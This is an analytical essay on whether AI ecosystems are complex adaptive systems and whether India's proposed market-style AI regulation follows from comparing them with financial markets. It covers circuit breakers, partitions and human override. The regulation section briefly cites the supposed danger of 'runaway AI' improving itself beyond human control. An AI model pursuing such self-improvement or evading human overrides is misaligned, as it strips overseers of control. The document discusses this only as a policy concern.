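# AI ecosystems as complex adaptive systems, and the limits of the comparison with financial markets

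## Complex adaptive systems, AI ecosystems and how to test a comparison

A complex adaptive system is a system of many interacting agents that change their behaviour in response to results and to one another. Economies, ecosystems and immune systems are the usual examples, and financial markets are often included. Some researchers and policy advisers now apply the idea to AI ecosystems, meaning AI models and agents together with the firms, users and infrastructure they interact with. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools over many steps, rather than only giving answers. If markets and AI ecosystems are systems of the same kind, the rules that stabilise markets might also suit AI, and a 2024 Indian working paper bases a regulatory scheme on this reasoning. The reasoning is sound only if the features that markets and AI ecosystems share are the ones that make the rules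 work.

### What makes a system complex and adaptive

Later writers on complexity keep returning to a description by Herbert Simon, an economist and computer scientist. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) declined to give a formal definition. He wrote that, roughly, a complex system has many parts that interact "in a nonsimple way", so that someone who knows every part and every law of interaction still cannot easily work out what the whole will do. He added that this difficulty is practical, since the whole contains nothing beyond its parts and their interactions. Emergence, in this sense, is a pattern of the whole system that no single part has and that is hard to infer from the parts.

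John Holland, the computer scientist who invented the genetic algorithm, was interested in the "adaptive" part of "complex adaptive systems". His 1992 essay in *Daedalus*, as summarised in Psych Safety's *Complex Adaptive Systems*, identifies three properties: the parts evolve or learn, their interactions produce aggregate behaviour that is more than a sum, and they anticipate, acting on internal models of what will happen. For example, the expectation of an oil shortage can raise prices even if no shortage comes. *Studying Complex Adaptive Systems* (Holland, 2006) gives a somewhat different list, in which agents signal to one another simultaneously, follow if/then rules, combine groups of rules as building blocks and change over time. Anticipation is no longer a separate item. Both lists keep the demanding requirement that the agents' own rules change with experience.

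Footpaths worn across a lawn show most of this on a small scale. Someone leaves the paved way to save a few steps and flattens the grass, which makes the same line slightly more comfortable for the next person. Helbing, Keltsch and Molnár, in *Modelling the Evolution of Human Trail Systems*, turned the process into a simulation. The comfort $G$ of a patch of ground changes at the rate

$$\frac{dG}{dt} = \frac{G_0 - G}{T} + I\left(1 - \frac{G}{G_{\max}}\right)N$$

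where $N$ (a simplification of their notation) stands for the number of people stepping on the patch per unit of time. The first term is regrowth. It pulls the ground back towards its natural state $G_0$, slowly if trails are durable and $T$ is large. The second term is trampling, with $I$ for the strength of a footprint, and its effect shrinks to nothing as the patch nears its maximum comfort $G_{\max}$. Each simulated walker then steers a compromise between the straight line to a destination and the pull of the trails in view.

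Trail systems show the textbook properties of complex adaptive systems. Use attracts more use, which is positive feedback, where a change causes more of the same change. Regrowth is negative feedback because it damps change, wiping out trails that few people take. The system is nonlinear, meaning that effects are out of proportion to causes, since a footstep on fresh grass alters the ground far more than one on a bare track. Trails to different destinations begin to merge. On a university campus in Stuttgart, they formed a network that no walker had designed, around an island of untouched grass, and the simulation produced the island too. The system is also path dependent. According to *Active Walker Model for the Formation of Human and Animal Trail Systems*, the history of a trail system's creation determines its pattern, so early walkers can matter more than late ones.

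Helbing and colleagues tested the model by comparing simulated layouts with photographs. This is a fairly forgiving test, although they had only two independent parameters to adjust. The model also has some experimental support. *Collective Information Processing and Pattern Formation in swarms, flocks and crowds* (2010) describes an experiment by Goldstone and Roberts in which many people moved through a virtual environment, trying to cut their travel costs by using trails that others had left. The trails they made matched several of the model's predictions.

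The lawn still shows only a limited form of adaptation. The simulated walkers change course when the ground changes, but they always choose their course by the same rule. They don't learn that a trail ends in mud or predict where the others will go. Holland thought the standard mathematics of equilibria and differential equations was of limited help for systems whose agents do change their rules, because the agents rarely settle down for long enough. He recommended computer models, now usually called agent-based models, in which one specifies the agents and watches what happens. He also warned that such models show what is possible but do not establish what actually happens.

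### Three things called an AI ecosystem

Simon observed that complex systems tend to be hierarchies of subsystems within subsystems, and that scientists routinely treat something very complicated as a simple unit. For example, one biologist might treat a cell as the unit, while another treats a protein that way. AI has the same nested structure, and people use the phrase "AI ecosystem" for at least three different levels of it.

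The smallest is the inside of one model, where a very large number of numerical parameters together turn an input into an output. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) note in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* that as developers add parameters, data and computing power, a model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve, yet the specific tasks it can do are hard to foresee and can seem to arrive suddenly. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, was built much like its predecessors but could pick up a new task from a few examples. They liken such changes to water freezing, but some of their evidence supports the comparison only weakly. They cite o3, a later OpenAI model, which solved over 25% of the problems in a mathematics benchmark where previous models had managed 2%. But o3 came out of a different way of training and using models, so the jump in its score does not show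 that the ability appears when any one quantity passes a threshold.

Simon's description fits a single model reasonably well, but Holland's does not. Control is highly centralised during training, when one procedure adjusts all the parameters towards an objective the developer has set. After release, the parameters normally stay fixed until the developer changes them. Nonlinearity and emergence are therefore plausible inside a model, but it is a stretch to describe its parts as "many agents adapting to one another".

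A population of deployed agents is a better candidate. These agents may read one another's output, bargain, or work on the same files. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes experiments in which agents built on different language models simulated an exchange of news on social media and formed conflicting AI-only echo chambers. These experiments show feedback and emergence, at least in simulation. Adaptation is more doubtful. An agent with fixed parameters can still respond to what it has just read and to notes it has kept, but if the notes are lost, so are the lesson and any path dependence based on them.

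In his abstract from the year after the *Daedalus* essay, Holland (1993) described the agents in a complex adaptive system as diverse. A thousand copies of one model are not very diverse, and may behave more like one trader with a thousand accounts than like a crowd. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* sets a further condition for what it calls adaptive emergence: a large population in which short-term positive feedback combines with long-term negative feedback. The lawn meets that condition, with quick trampling as the positive feedback and slow regrowth as the negative. It is not obvious what would supply the long-term negative feedback among AI agents.

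The AI industry includes developers, suppliers of chips and computing, firms that deploy the models, and users. It plausibly has all the properties of a complex adaptive system, including the anticipation that Holland stressed in 1992, since firms act on the regulation they expect. Paz (2025), in *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance*, describes firms that split up or rearrange their products to stay below a regulatory threshold (adaptation) and early entrants whose stock of data keeps rivals out (path dependence). Kolt and colleagues add an industry-wide feedback loop in which text written by today's models ends up in the training data of later ones, and errors may compound. They also note that model-generated data was central to building some reasoning models, so the loop is not always harmful. Most of this evidence consists of illustrations rather than measurements, and Paz remarks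 that AI governance largely lacks the dense long-run data that education researchers have.

An argument made at one of these levels does not automatically hold at another. Even if abilities do appear abruptly as models grow, it does not follow that ten thousand agents built on such a model will all rush to the same website, because that depends on what each agent sees and how it responds to the others. Similarly, if firms cleverly avoid regulation, that is no evidence that their software agents form echo chambers. One level can still affect another. Kolt and colleagues point out that a small defect in a widely used model can spread to every product that depends on it. But each such causal route has to be traced, and calling both levels "complex" does not do that. The comparison with markets is ambiguous in the same way, because it could be between AI agents and individual traders or between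 the AI industry and the financial industry.

### The market vocabulary

Traders are the people, firms and programs that buy and sell. An exchange matches their orders. For each stock, it keeps an order book, which lists the standing offers to buy and sell, with the price and quantity of each. If the book lists 100 shares for sale at $10.00, 100 at $10.05 and 100 at $10.40, a trader who wants to buy 300 shares at once has to take all three offers, and the last traded price jumps to $10.40. If thousands of shares had been on offer near $10.00, the same order would hardly have moved the price. Liquidity is a market's capacity to absorb trades without much change in price. It consists largely of offers that traders can withdraw, so it can disappear quickly.

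Leverage is using borrowed money to hold more assets than one's own funds would buy. An institution's own funds are its capital, which absorbs any losses before its creditors do. A fund with $10 million of capital that borrows $90 million can hold $100 million in shares, ten times its capital. If the shares fall by 5%, the holding is worth $95 million, the debt is still $90 million, and the capital has halved to $5 million. The fund now holds nineteen times its capital. To get back to ten times, it must sell $45 million of shares, nearly half of its holding. Those sales push the price down for every other leveraged holder. This is positive feedback, as in the lawn example, but it is faster and involves creditors.

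Margin and clearing both concern what happens when someone cannot pay. Margin is the collateral that a trader deposits with a broker or clearing house against possible losses. When losses mount, the broker or clearing house demands more, and a trader without the cash has to sell. Clearing is the work done between agreeing a trade and completing it. In many markets, a clearing house acts as the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer, so that one trader's default does not fall directly on the other party to the trade.

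The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, classifies markets outright as complex adaptive systems in its 2025 report *Reframing Financial Markets as Complex Systems*. Among other evidence, it cites turbulent periods that cluster together and extreme price moves that are more common than a bell curve would predict.

### When a likeness supports a conclusion

If markets are complex adaptive systems and two of the three AI levels may be too, the next step is to draw an analogy between them. Simon was wary of that step. He wrote that analogies can help or mislead, depending on whether the similarities are significant or superficial. Philosophers of science have since tried to spell out the difference, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) collects their attempts.

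An argument from analogy starts from a source that people understand fairly well and draws a conclusion about a less familiar target. Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, compared the source and target in a table. In her terms, which go back to the economist John Maynard Keynes, the known similarities are the positive analogy, the known differences are the negative analogy, and everything true of the source that may or may not be true of the target is the neutral analogy. The conclusion always comes from the neutral analogy. In 1785, for example, Thomas Reid argued that other planets might be inhabited because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons.

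Reid's argument looks weak today, and adding similarities would not necessarily have strengthened it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which greater similarity weakens an argument. Biologists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that Mars might harbour simple life. Present-day Mars resembles those lakes more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago does, because it too is freezing. But cold hinders life, so the extra similarity counts against the conclusion, and ancient Mars is more likely to have had life even though it resembles the lakes less.

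Hesse's remedy was to check the columns of the table as well as the rows. In the source, the shared features must be causally related to the feature in the conclusion, and the known differences must not include any essential part of that relation. For instance, scientists once modelled heat as a fluid, but Hesse held that the analogy became unacceptable once they found that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved. The philosopher Paul Bartha loosened her causal requirement, which would rule out analogies in mathematics, but kept the central idea in two conditions. The source must have a clear connection between the shared features and the result, and there must be reason to think that the same connection could hold in the target, with no critical disanalogy (a difference that weakens the inference). In practice, this means identifying what produces the result in the source and then checking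 whether the target has it too.

John Norton, another philosopher of science, holds that no general criteria, such as Bartha's, can certify an analogy, and that whether each one holds depends on facts about the particular systems involved. Bartha's conditions remain useful for comparing AI with markets because they show which facts to look for, but Norton is right that someone still has to find those facts.

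Paz makes a useful test case because he states his argument plainly. He developed a framework for analysing why engineering students drop out, and proposes applying its methods to AI regulation because universities and AI ecosystems share five properties: nonlinearity, emergence, feedback loops, strategic adaptation and path dependence. This positive analogy is long, but a coral reef arguably has all five properties too, and that would not justify regulating AI with methods from reef management. Bartha's standard requires asking what made the methods work on students. Judging by Paz's own account, they worked in good part because universities have rich records of individual students and see results within semesters or years. He finds both conditions largely missing in AI governance. Some of his advice, such as having regulators simulate how firms will respond to a rule before imposing it,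 may still be sound, but for reasons other than the five shared properties.

### A small case: halting fast agents

Many exchanges have circuit breakers, rules that automatically halt trading when prices move past a set limit. Markets contain fast automated agents, and the AI ecosystem increasingly does too, at the level of deployed agents. Assuming for this example that trading halts do calm a falling market, would a similar halt work in the AI ecosystem?

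Speed is part of the positive analogy, but the case for a halt shouldn't rest on it, because speed only explains why people want one. A trading halt can work for three other reasons. The exchange runs the order book, so trading there stops when it stops matching orders. A share is unchanged by fifteen minutes without trades. Finally, time can fix the underlying problem, which is that sellers have outpaced buyers. A pause lets buyers read the news and place orders while leveraged traders find cash for their margin.

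Among AI agents, the first of these is mostly in the negative analogy. Agents from different developers run on many companies' servers and on private machines, so no single operator can stop them all, though each can stop the ones it hosts. The second holds only for some tasks. Stopping an agent halfway through reading a report does no harm, but stopping it halfway through moving a customer database may leave things worse than if it had finished or never begun. The third is neutral. A pause can bring buyers back to a market, but if agents went wrong because they share a faulty instruction, they will carry on as before unless a person uses the pause to find the fault.

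The argument from speed therefore fails, but a narrower one holds. A halt has a fair chance of working when one company hosts all the agents, their tasks can safely stop midway, and its staff can diagnose the problem in the time they gain. This argument hardly depends on the comparison with the stock market. Holland reported that every complex adaptive system anyone has studied carefully has lever points, where a simple intervention has a lasting and directed effect, as a vaccine does in an immune system. He added that no theory tells us where to look for them. Putting markets and AI agents in the same class may be a reason to expect that the agents have a lever point too, but it is no reason to expect it in the same place where exchanges found theirs.

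## The argument for governing AI as markets are governed

*A Complex Adaptive System Framework to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (Sanyal, Sharma and Dudani, 2024) proposed that India regulate AI much as it regulates its financial markets. The Economic Advisory Council to India's Prime Minister, whose members include the economist Sanjeev Sanyal, issued it as a working paper in January 2024. The proposal is not government policy. According to a disclaimer near the front, the three authors alone are responsible for the paper's facts and opinions, and neither the council nor the government vouches for its accuracy.

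### The working paper

Regulators commonly assess a technology's risks first and then write rules to match. Sanyal and colleagues think this fails for AI because small changes can have large, unforeseen effects. They fault the European Union for sorting AI systems by risk, since that assumes someone can classify the risks in advance, and they think the United States and Britain leave too much to companies. They add that China's direct bureaucratic control can fail too, citing the "likely" lab-leak origin of Covid-19, which is disputed and only loosely related to AI.

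Their alternative is to treat AI as a complex adaptive system. They describe such systems roughly as Holland did. In AI, the agents are algorithms, which follow basic protocols, produce sophisticated behaviour together and revise their own rules as circumstances change. In their main example, a second program chooses the settings of a facial recognition program by working through billions of small variations. If the second program develops in an unexpected way, the facial recognition program may change drastically.

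They derive five principles from this and find precedents for them in financial regulation. SEBI and the SEC, in the last row of the table, are the securities regulators of India and the United States.

| Principle | What it would require for AI | Market counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails and partitions | Fixed limits on what a system may do, and walls between systems | Margin requirements, settlement periods, exposure limits |
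| Manual overrides and authorisation chokepoints | People who can halt a system, and several qualified people to approve any high-risk action | Circuit breakers, insolvency law |
| Transparency and explainability | Open licences for core algorithms, standard factsheets, regular audits | Audited accounts, disclosure rules |
| Distinct accountability | Liability fixed in advance among developers, operators and users, with mandatory incident reports | Personal liability of directors, audit committees |
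| A specialist regulator | Real-time monitoring and a national register of algorithms | SEBI, the SEC |

The most sweeping proposal is the partitions, which Sanyal and colleagues want around every AI system, whatever its perceived risk, so that a malfunction in one cannot set off a malfunction in another. Operators would run AI programs in sealed computing environments, and the state would discourage an "Internet of Everything". They compare partitions to firebreaks in a forest, but they name no market institution that works like a firebreak. Margin requirements and exposure limits restrict how much a trader can lose, but they do not separate traders from one another. A clearing house, if anything, ties all of them to the same institution.

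Some of the other pairings are also loose. For example, the paper calls insolvency law an "ultimate override", but courts can take years to wind up a company, and a process that slow would be little help with a program that is misbehaving now.

By their own account, markets offer no precedent for the danger they list first in their summary, "runaway AI" that improves itself beyond human control. Their introduction also describes AI's ability to improve past human comprehension as "the real problem". Yet they acknowledge that recursive self-improvement, a process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help more, has "no parallel in capital markets". They say that the general principles still carry over.

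### From shared complexity to shared rules

The argument has three premises: AI is a complex adaptive system, financial markets are too, and regulation keeps markets in reasonable order. The conclusion is that similar regulation would keep AI in order.

A weaker conclusion does follow, which is that people can regulate a system they can't predict. In a 2025 podcast, reported in Business Today's *‘SEBI for AI’* (2025), Sanyal pointed out that nobody needs to know where a share price is heading to regulate the stock market, and asked why AI should be different. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks regulation must wait for reliable forecasts, but it doesn't show which rules would work for AI.

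Market regulation also depends on prediction more than Sanyal suggests. A clearing house sets margin by estimating how far a price could plausibly move before a defaulting trader's position can be closed out. It does not forecast the price itself, but it can estimate the size of the move because it has years of price data. Sanyal and colleagues describe themselves as "agnostic to risk assessment", yet margin is a form of risk assessment. Their own scheme uses risk assessment too. They require approval from several people only for "high-risk actions", and in their discussion of liability they sort sectors and apps by risk level, which is close to what they criticise the EU for doing.

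The argument also assumes that regulation works in markets. The working paper says that it has proven effective over decades of turmoil but offers no evidence, which the 2008 financial crisis gives some reason to ask for. The US Congress created the SEC in 1934, after the crash of 1929, and American exchanges adopted market-wide circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987. Both measures were attempts to fix what had gone wrong in a particular market, not applications of complexity theory, and this is the reactive rule-making that the working paper criticizes. Even if the rules have worked, their record is evidence about markets, which have brokers, prices and exchanges, and not yet about complex adaptive systems in general.

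The premise about AI has a different problem, because the paper uses "AI" to mean several things. It proposes partitions between distinct systems and also "within deep learning AI models". In its conclusion, the interacting parts are "components like machine learning and neural networks", but neural networks are one method of machine learning, and the two do not interact as agents do. A footnote says the regulation is aimed at the people and organisations that make and use AI, rather than at the technology itself. The paper therefore covers the inside of a model, a population of systems and the industry, and treats what holds for one as holding for the others.

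A partition between two deployed systems, for example, is ordinary engineering, since an operator can deny one program access to the other's network. It is unclear what a partition inside a neural network would be. Training adjusts the parameters together, and a typical output depends on many of them, so there is no obvious place for a barrier that would stop a fault but let useful computation through. The facial recognition example doesn't help, because it concerns one developer's tool tuning one product, which the developer can test before release. That is very different from traders watching and reacting to one another.

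The comparison is most natural at the industry level. SEBI supervises firms and the people who run them, and AI developers are also firms with money to lose. Liability, audits, incident reports and a specialist regulator could plausibly influence how they behave. But these measures also work on airlines and drug companies, so the case for them hardly depends on AI being a complex system or resembling a market.

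### Rahul Matthan's objections

Sanyal and colleagues thank Rahul Matthan, a partner at the law firm Trilegal, for his help. He replied the following month in *CAS Regulations for AI* (2024), first published in the newspaper Mint. He called the framing "refreshingly novel" and supported an expert regulator that could amend rules quickly, but he disagreed with most of the rest.

He argued that partitioning AI systems now would be virtually impossible because developers build them in modules, with common components lower down and most customisation on top. He said a country could still "air-gap" its weapons or power grids, or physically disconnect them from other networks, but it would have to build their AI from scratch and give up the benefits of existing work.

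That concession covers much of the purpose of partitions, since a spreading failure would do most harm in weapons and power grids. Modularity also helps with control, because modules connect through interfaces, where an operator can check, limit or cut off what passes. The sealed-off computing environments in the working paper restrict what a program can reach while it runs, without requiring anyone to rebuild the model inside.

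Matthan's point about common components brings out a problem with partitions. A partition guards against contagion, in which a failure spreads from one agent to another through their connections. It does much less against a common shock, which hits many agents at once because they share something. In his 2025 podcast, Sanyal cited as a warning the previous year's outages, when a software update stopped airports and cash machines. If he meant the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, as seems likely, the computers crashed because each had received the same faulty update. A partition between airports and banks does not prevent such a failure when both buy from the same supplier.

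Matthan's second objection is that no single party can be held accountable. AI products call one another through programming interfaces, and services such as Zapier let people who can't code chain them together. When the resulting chain does harm, it may be impossible to tell which person or company caused it.

This is a serious difficulty if the law has to find a single cause. But the law can instead assign responsibility by role, and the working paper recommends dividing duties among developers, operators and users. Indian regulators have since moved in this direction. In March 2026, SEBI's chairman, Tuhin Kanta Pandey, told an interviewer that "you can't blame it on technology" and that responsibility lies with the intermediary or the person using it, according to Business Today's *How Sebi chief is combating influencers with AI*. He repeated in August that firms under SEBI remain responsible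 for their AI tools, as reported in IANS's *AI use by SEBI-regulated entities remains their responsibility for using tools* (2026). In October, India's telecom regulator proposed that phone companies be responsible for the AI in their networks, even if they bought it from a vendor, according to Hindustan Times' *As it readies AI consultation paper, MeitY weighs sector-specific approach* (MeitY is the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology).

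Such a rule settles who pays, but it may burden a firm that cannot inspect the model it bought. It is also of limited use when a hobbyist with little money and no licence to lose chained the services together.

Matthan was just as sceptical of human oversight. People adopted automation partly to get away from biased human decisions, he wrote, and humans are now too slow to keep up with the machines. This is a strong argument against relying on a person to watch a fast system and intervene in time. It is a weaker argument against requiring approval before an action, because the action waits until the person responds. The drawbacks of approval are that delay and the risk that people who must approve hundreds of actions a day will stop reading them. Sanyal and colleagues also suggest building prohibitions on extreme outcomes into the algorithm, which don't depend on human reactions.

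A more careful comparison with markets could have helped the paper here. Its conclusion lists "Circuit Breakers/ Manual Overrides" as a single principle, but an exchange's circuit breaker trips automatically, which answers the objection about speed. However, it relies on measuring prices, and AI systems have no obvious equivalent.

Matthan's last objection is that making an AI system explainable often makes it perform worse. If a system reads medical scans far more accurately than a person, he would rather have the accurate reading than an explanation. Market regulation again provides a better reply than the working paper does. Disclosure rules make companies publish audited accounts, but nobody has to explain why a share closed at a particular price. Equivalent rules for AI would make developers disclose how they built and tested a system, as in the proposed factsheets, without requiring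 them to explain every output.

### Two other routes from markets to AI

An earlier comparison of AI with markets draws the same contrast between open accounts and opaque prices, but it starts from a different similarity. *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* (Danzig, 2022), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, treats all three as inventions for processing more information than a human mind can. Each reduces reality to narrow inputs (bits, entries on forms, prices) and looks for patterns in them. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, uses deep learning as his main example of machine intelligence, so he is comparing a single kind of program with an entire market.

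Danzig infers that several troubling features of AI are familiar. Markets and bureaucracies are also opaque, brittle and short of common sense, and people have learned to live with them. People widely accept the unpredictability of stock markets, and Danzig remarks that we would not need markets if they were predictable. He also expects AI to follow the history of markets and bureaucracies, in which failures exposed the values built into a system and led to regulation.

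For day-to-day control, though, Danzig uses bureaucracy as his model. He compares an evolving AI system to a junior official, whom superiors train and certify and then keep reassessing through probation, audit, promotion or removal. Continued reassessment suits a system that will encounter situations nobody foresaw during testing. The comparison is imperfect because the prospect of promotion usually motivates an official but may not motivate a program, though reassessment is useful even without that motive.

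Two of his observations count against applying market rules wholesale to AI. The first is that the three systems get their information differently: "markets seduce, bureaucracies command, and machines scavenge". Traders give information to a market to make money, and can stay away if the rules are bad. People whose writing ends up in a training set may have had no such choice, so rules that depend on willingness to take part would have less effect. He also warns that controls on markets and bureaucracies developed alongside them over centuries, and that there will be less time to develop controls on AI. Sanyal and colleagues themselves praise SEBI and the SEC for oversight "honed over decades". If that experience is what makes these regulators good, a new AI regulator could copy their powers and still be less effective.

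In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025), Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans make a related argument that a large model is better understood as a way for people to use information that others have accumulated than as an intelligent agent. Writing, print, markets and bureaucracies have also helped people use such information. A price condenses what many buyers and sellers know into one number, much as a model condenses a huge body of text into something that answers questions. Bloomberg Law's *What Markets Can Teach Us About Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opens with what sounds like a description of AI, a seemingly all-knowing system that lacks common sense and may be impossible to control, and then reveals that it is describing the US stock market.

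If Farrell and his co-authors are right, the history of earlier social technologies is a good guide to what to ask about AI, such as who gains from it and which institutions have to develop around it. That does not mean a trading halt or a margin requirement would work on a model. In their comparison, as in Danzig's, the model corresponds to the whole market, whereas Sanyal's case for circuit breakers and firewalls requires AI systems to correspond to the traders inside it. The comparisons therefore support one another less than their shared vocabulary suggests. They also conflict over "runaway AI", the worry that a system will pursue its own improvement, which is hard to picture for someone who sees large models as a kind of library or price system. The social view is more convincing for a model that answers questions than for an AI agent that uses the model to move money or edit files,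 because the agent takes actions as well as providing information.

### What became of the proposal

In the same 2025 podcast, Sanyal called for an independent AI regulator modelled on SEBI, with circuit breakers, compulsory explainability audits and firewalls between, for example, financial and infrastructure AI. He also wanted foreign companies operating in India to explain how their systems work.

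The government chose a different approach that November. MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) rest on seven principles, or "sutras", which include accountability and the understandability of AI systems. As the law firm JSA explains, they rely on existing statutes and sectoral regulators and propose no comprehensive AI law for now. They also provide for new bodies, which the government's press office, PIB, lists as an AI Governance Group, a Technology and Policy Expert Committee and an AI Safety Institute. None of these is an AI equivalent of SEBI, India's securities regulator. Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at IIT Madras, headed the drafting committee, according to the news report *India’s new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025). Sanyal and colleagues had thanked him, so he probably knew of their proposal, though that doesn't tell us what he thought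 of it.

India's position has since shifted. In April 2026 the ministry set up an inter-ministerial body, the AI Governance and Economic Group, which was expected to press for a unified legal framework for AI companies (Aryan 2026, *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies*). By September the government was saying that India might need a dedicated AI law. Pattanaik (2026), in *From Guidelines to Law*, welcomed the change but argued that the law should bind the state as strictly as business. On 8 October the electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper within 30 days (Business Standard, *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days*). He added that a law alone could not regulate AI and that industry would have to do much of the work.

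In early November officials were still drafting the paper, and one told the Hindustan Times that sectoral regulators should go ahead, as SEBI and the central bank had already done. One of the paper's questions was to be who should regulate AI. Two other reports circulating that month, both based on unnamed sources, are hard to reconcile. NDTV Profit's *AI Models May Need To Pass Tests Before Launch* reports that a draft law is in its final stages and may include separate safety requirements for the most powerful models. NDTV's *AI Liability Framework, Safety Institute* reports that officials want to avoid an entirely new regulatory architecture, and that drafting of legislation will begin only after public consultation.

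Mint's *AI governance* (2026) reports that the central bank issued draft guidelines on managing model risk in June and that SEBI extended its rules for retail algorithmic trading to all stockbrokers in April. The telecom regulator's October proposals include human oversight and incident reporting. Sanyal and colleagues had recommended both, but these ideas are so common in AI policy that the overlap is weak evidence of influence.

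SEBI regulates the AI used in India's securities markets. It has an advantage over a new agency because it already knows the firms and what can go wrong in their business. But this does little to address Sanyal's original worry about failures that spread from one sector to another. A bank, a phone company and a hospital can depend on the same model while answering to three different regulators, and unless the new coordinating group takes this on, it may be no one's job to notice that they share it.

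## How adapting agents produce collective behaviour nobody planned

Sanyal and colleagues want partitions and overrides because they expect interacting AI systems to do things that nobody intended. Economists and physicists have studied how this happens in models small enough to analyse. Each agent follows a few simple rules and adjusts to results, and the agents' collective behaviour may settle down, swing violently or produce bubbles. The outcome depends heavily on how much the agents differ and how fast they learn.

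### One hundred people and a bar

*Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (Arthur, 1994) uses the example of El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe with Irish music on Thursdays. Each week 100 people decide independently whether to go, knowing only how many came in past weeks. The evening is pleasant if fewer than 60 turn up, so people go if they expect fewer than 60 and stay home otherwise.

Suppose 35 out of 100 people went to a bar last week, and all 100 predict that each week's attendance will match the week before. They expect room, so they all go. The next week they expect a crowd of 100, so nobody goes. The week after, they expect an empty bar, so all 100 go again. Attendance swings between 100 and 0 for as long as everyone keeps predicting this way.

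Learning doesn't stop the swings if everyone learns the same way. If each person gets a second rule, "same as two weeks ago", and uses whichever rule has predicted better, everyone adopts the new one because it predicts the swings perfectly. But when it next predicts a full bar, everyone stays home and the rule fails. The opposite prediction fails too, as Arthur noted: "If all believe few will go, all will go." People with the same rules and the same history always do the same thing, so attendance can only be 0 or 100.

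Arthur then ran computer experiments in which people used different rules to predict attendance. He wrote several dozen rules and gave each person a random handful, for example 6 or 12. Each person acted on whichever of their own rules had been most accurate so far. Suppose attendance in the last five weeks was 76, 40, 56, 22 and 35. "Same as last week" predicts 35, "same as five weeks ago" predicts 76, and a rule that mirrors last week's figure around 50 predicts 65. Someone relying on the first rule goes to the bar, and someone relying on either of the others stays home.

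Average attendance always converged to 60. On average, 40% of the rules in use predicted more than 60 and 60% predicted fewer, although individuals kept switching rules. Arthur explains that this balance corrects itself. If 70% of the rules in use predicted more than 60 for some time, only about 30 people would come. Rules that predicted about 30 would then look accurate, more people would adopt them, and attendance would rise. This correction requires some variety in the rules, because if every available rule predicted fewer than 60, all 100 people would always go.

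An average attendance of 60 is weak evidence of coordination, though. In *Shedding light on El Farol*, Challet showed that even "zero-intelligence" agents, which act as simple automata, can settle at the comfortable level. If each person went with a probability of 0.6, average attendance would also be 60, and attendance in a typical week would be within about five of that. The size of the swings is therefore a better measure of coordination than the average.

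### The minority game

The minority game, a simplified version of the bar problem, is mainly about swings. The physicists Challet and Zhang introduced it in 1997 in *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*. An odd number of agents, $N$, simultaneously choose group 0 or group 1, and everyone in the smaller group wins a point. The agents know only which group won in each of the last $m$ rounds.

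An agent's strategy is a table that names a group for every possible history of that length. With a memory of three rounds there are $2^3 = 8$ possible histories. One of Challet and Zhang's examples, turned on its side, looks like this:

| Last three winners | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group to join | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

At the start, each agent receives a few such tables at random, and their contents never change. After each round, the agent gives a point to every table that had the winning group as its entry for that round, including tables it didn't use. Each round it plays the table with the most points. If the last three winners were 0, 1 and 1, an agent playing the table above joins group 1. If group 0 turns out to be smaller, this table gets no point, and each of the agent's other tables gets one if its entry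 was group 0. The history that everyone sees then becomes 1, 1, 0.

With 101 agents, at most 50 can win in any round, and fewer win when the split is more uneven. If they all flipped coins, each group's size would typically differ from half the total by about five, and on average 46 or 47 agents would win.

Savit, Manuca and Riolo found in *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses* that the size of the swings relative to the population depends largely on one control parameter, $2^m/N$, which is the number of rows in a table divided by the number of agents. The results below are for 101 agents with two tables each.

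| Memory $m$ | Rows $2^m$ | $2^m/N$ | Possible tables | Swings compared with coin flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 0.08 | 256 | Much larger |
| 5 | 32 | 0.32 | About 4 billion | Smaller |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10.1 | About $10^{308}$ | Nearly the same |

The swings are smallest at a memory of six, where the ratio is about 0.63.

With a memory of three, the agents crowd together. The first time any given history occurs, say 0, 1, 1, no table has an advantage and the agents split roughly evenly. Suppose group 1 is slightly smaller and wins. Every table that lists "join 1" for that history gains a point, so agents prefer those tables the next time it occurs. Each agent has two random tables, so about a quarter of the agents have "join 0" in both. The other 76 or so of the 101 agents join group 1, and group 0 wins with about 25 members, half the largest possible winning group. The tables that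 list "join 0" then gain a point, which levels the scores, and the third occurrence produces another roughly even split. Savit and colleagues found this alternation for every history in the crowded region. The crowd forms because so many agents correctly learn the same thing from the previous occurrence.

At a memory of five, the tables are long enough for agents to differ in useful ways. In *The Minority Game*, Moro explains the improvement with crowds and "anticrowds". Agents whose best tables are alike form a crowd, those playing nearly opposite tables form an anticrowd, and the two groups' choices largely cancel out. The scoring encourages this because a table that resembles many others keeps landing in the majority and losing points. Luck also matters. Savit and colleagues ran each setting 32 times, and at memories below six the results varied widely with the tables the agents happened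 to receive.

With a memory of ten, each table has 1,024 rows, one for each possible history. Two agents that balance each other after one history may well clash after the next, and coordinating across all the rows is very hard. The agents' choices are nearly unrelated, so the result is close to what they would get by flipping coins.

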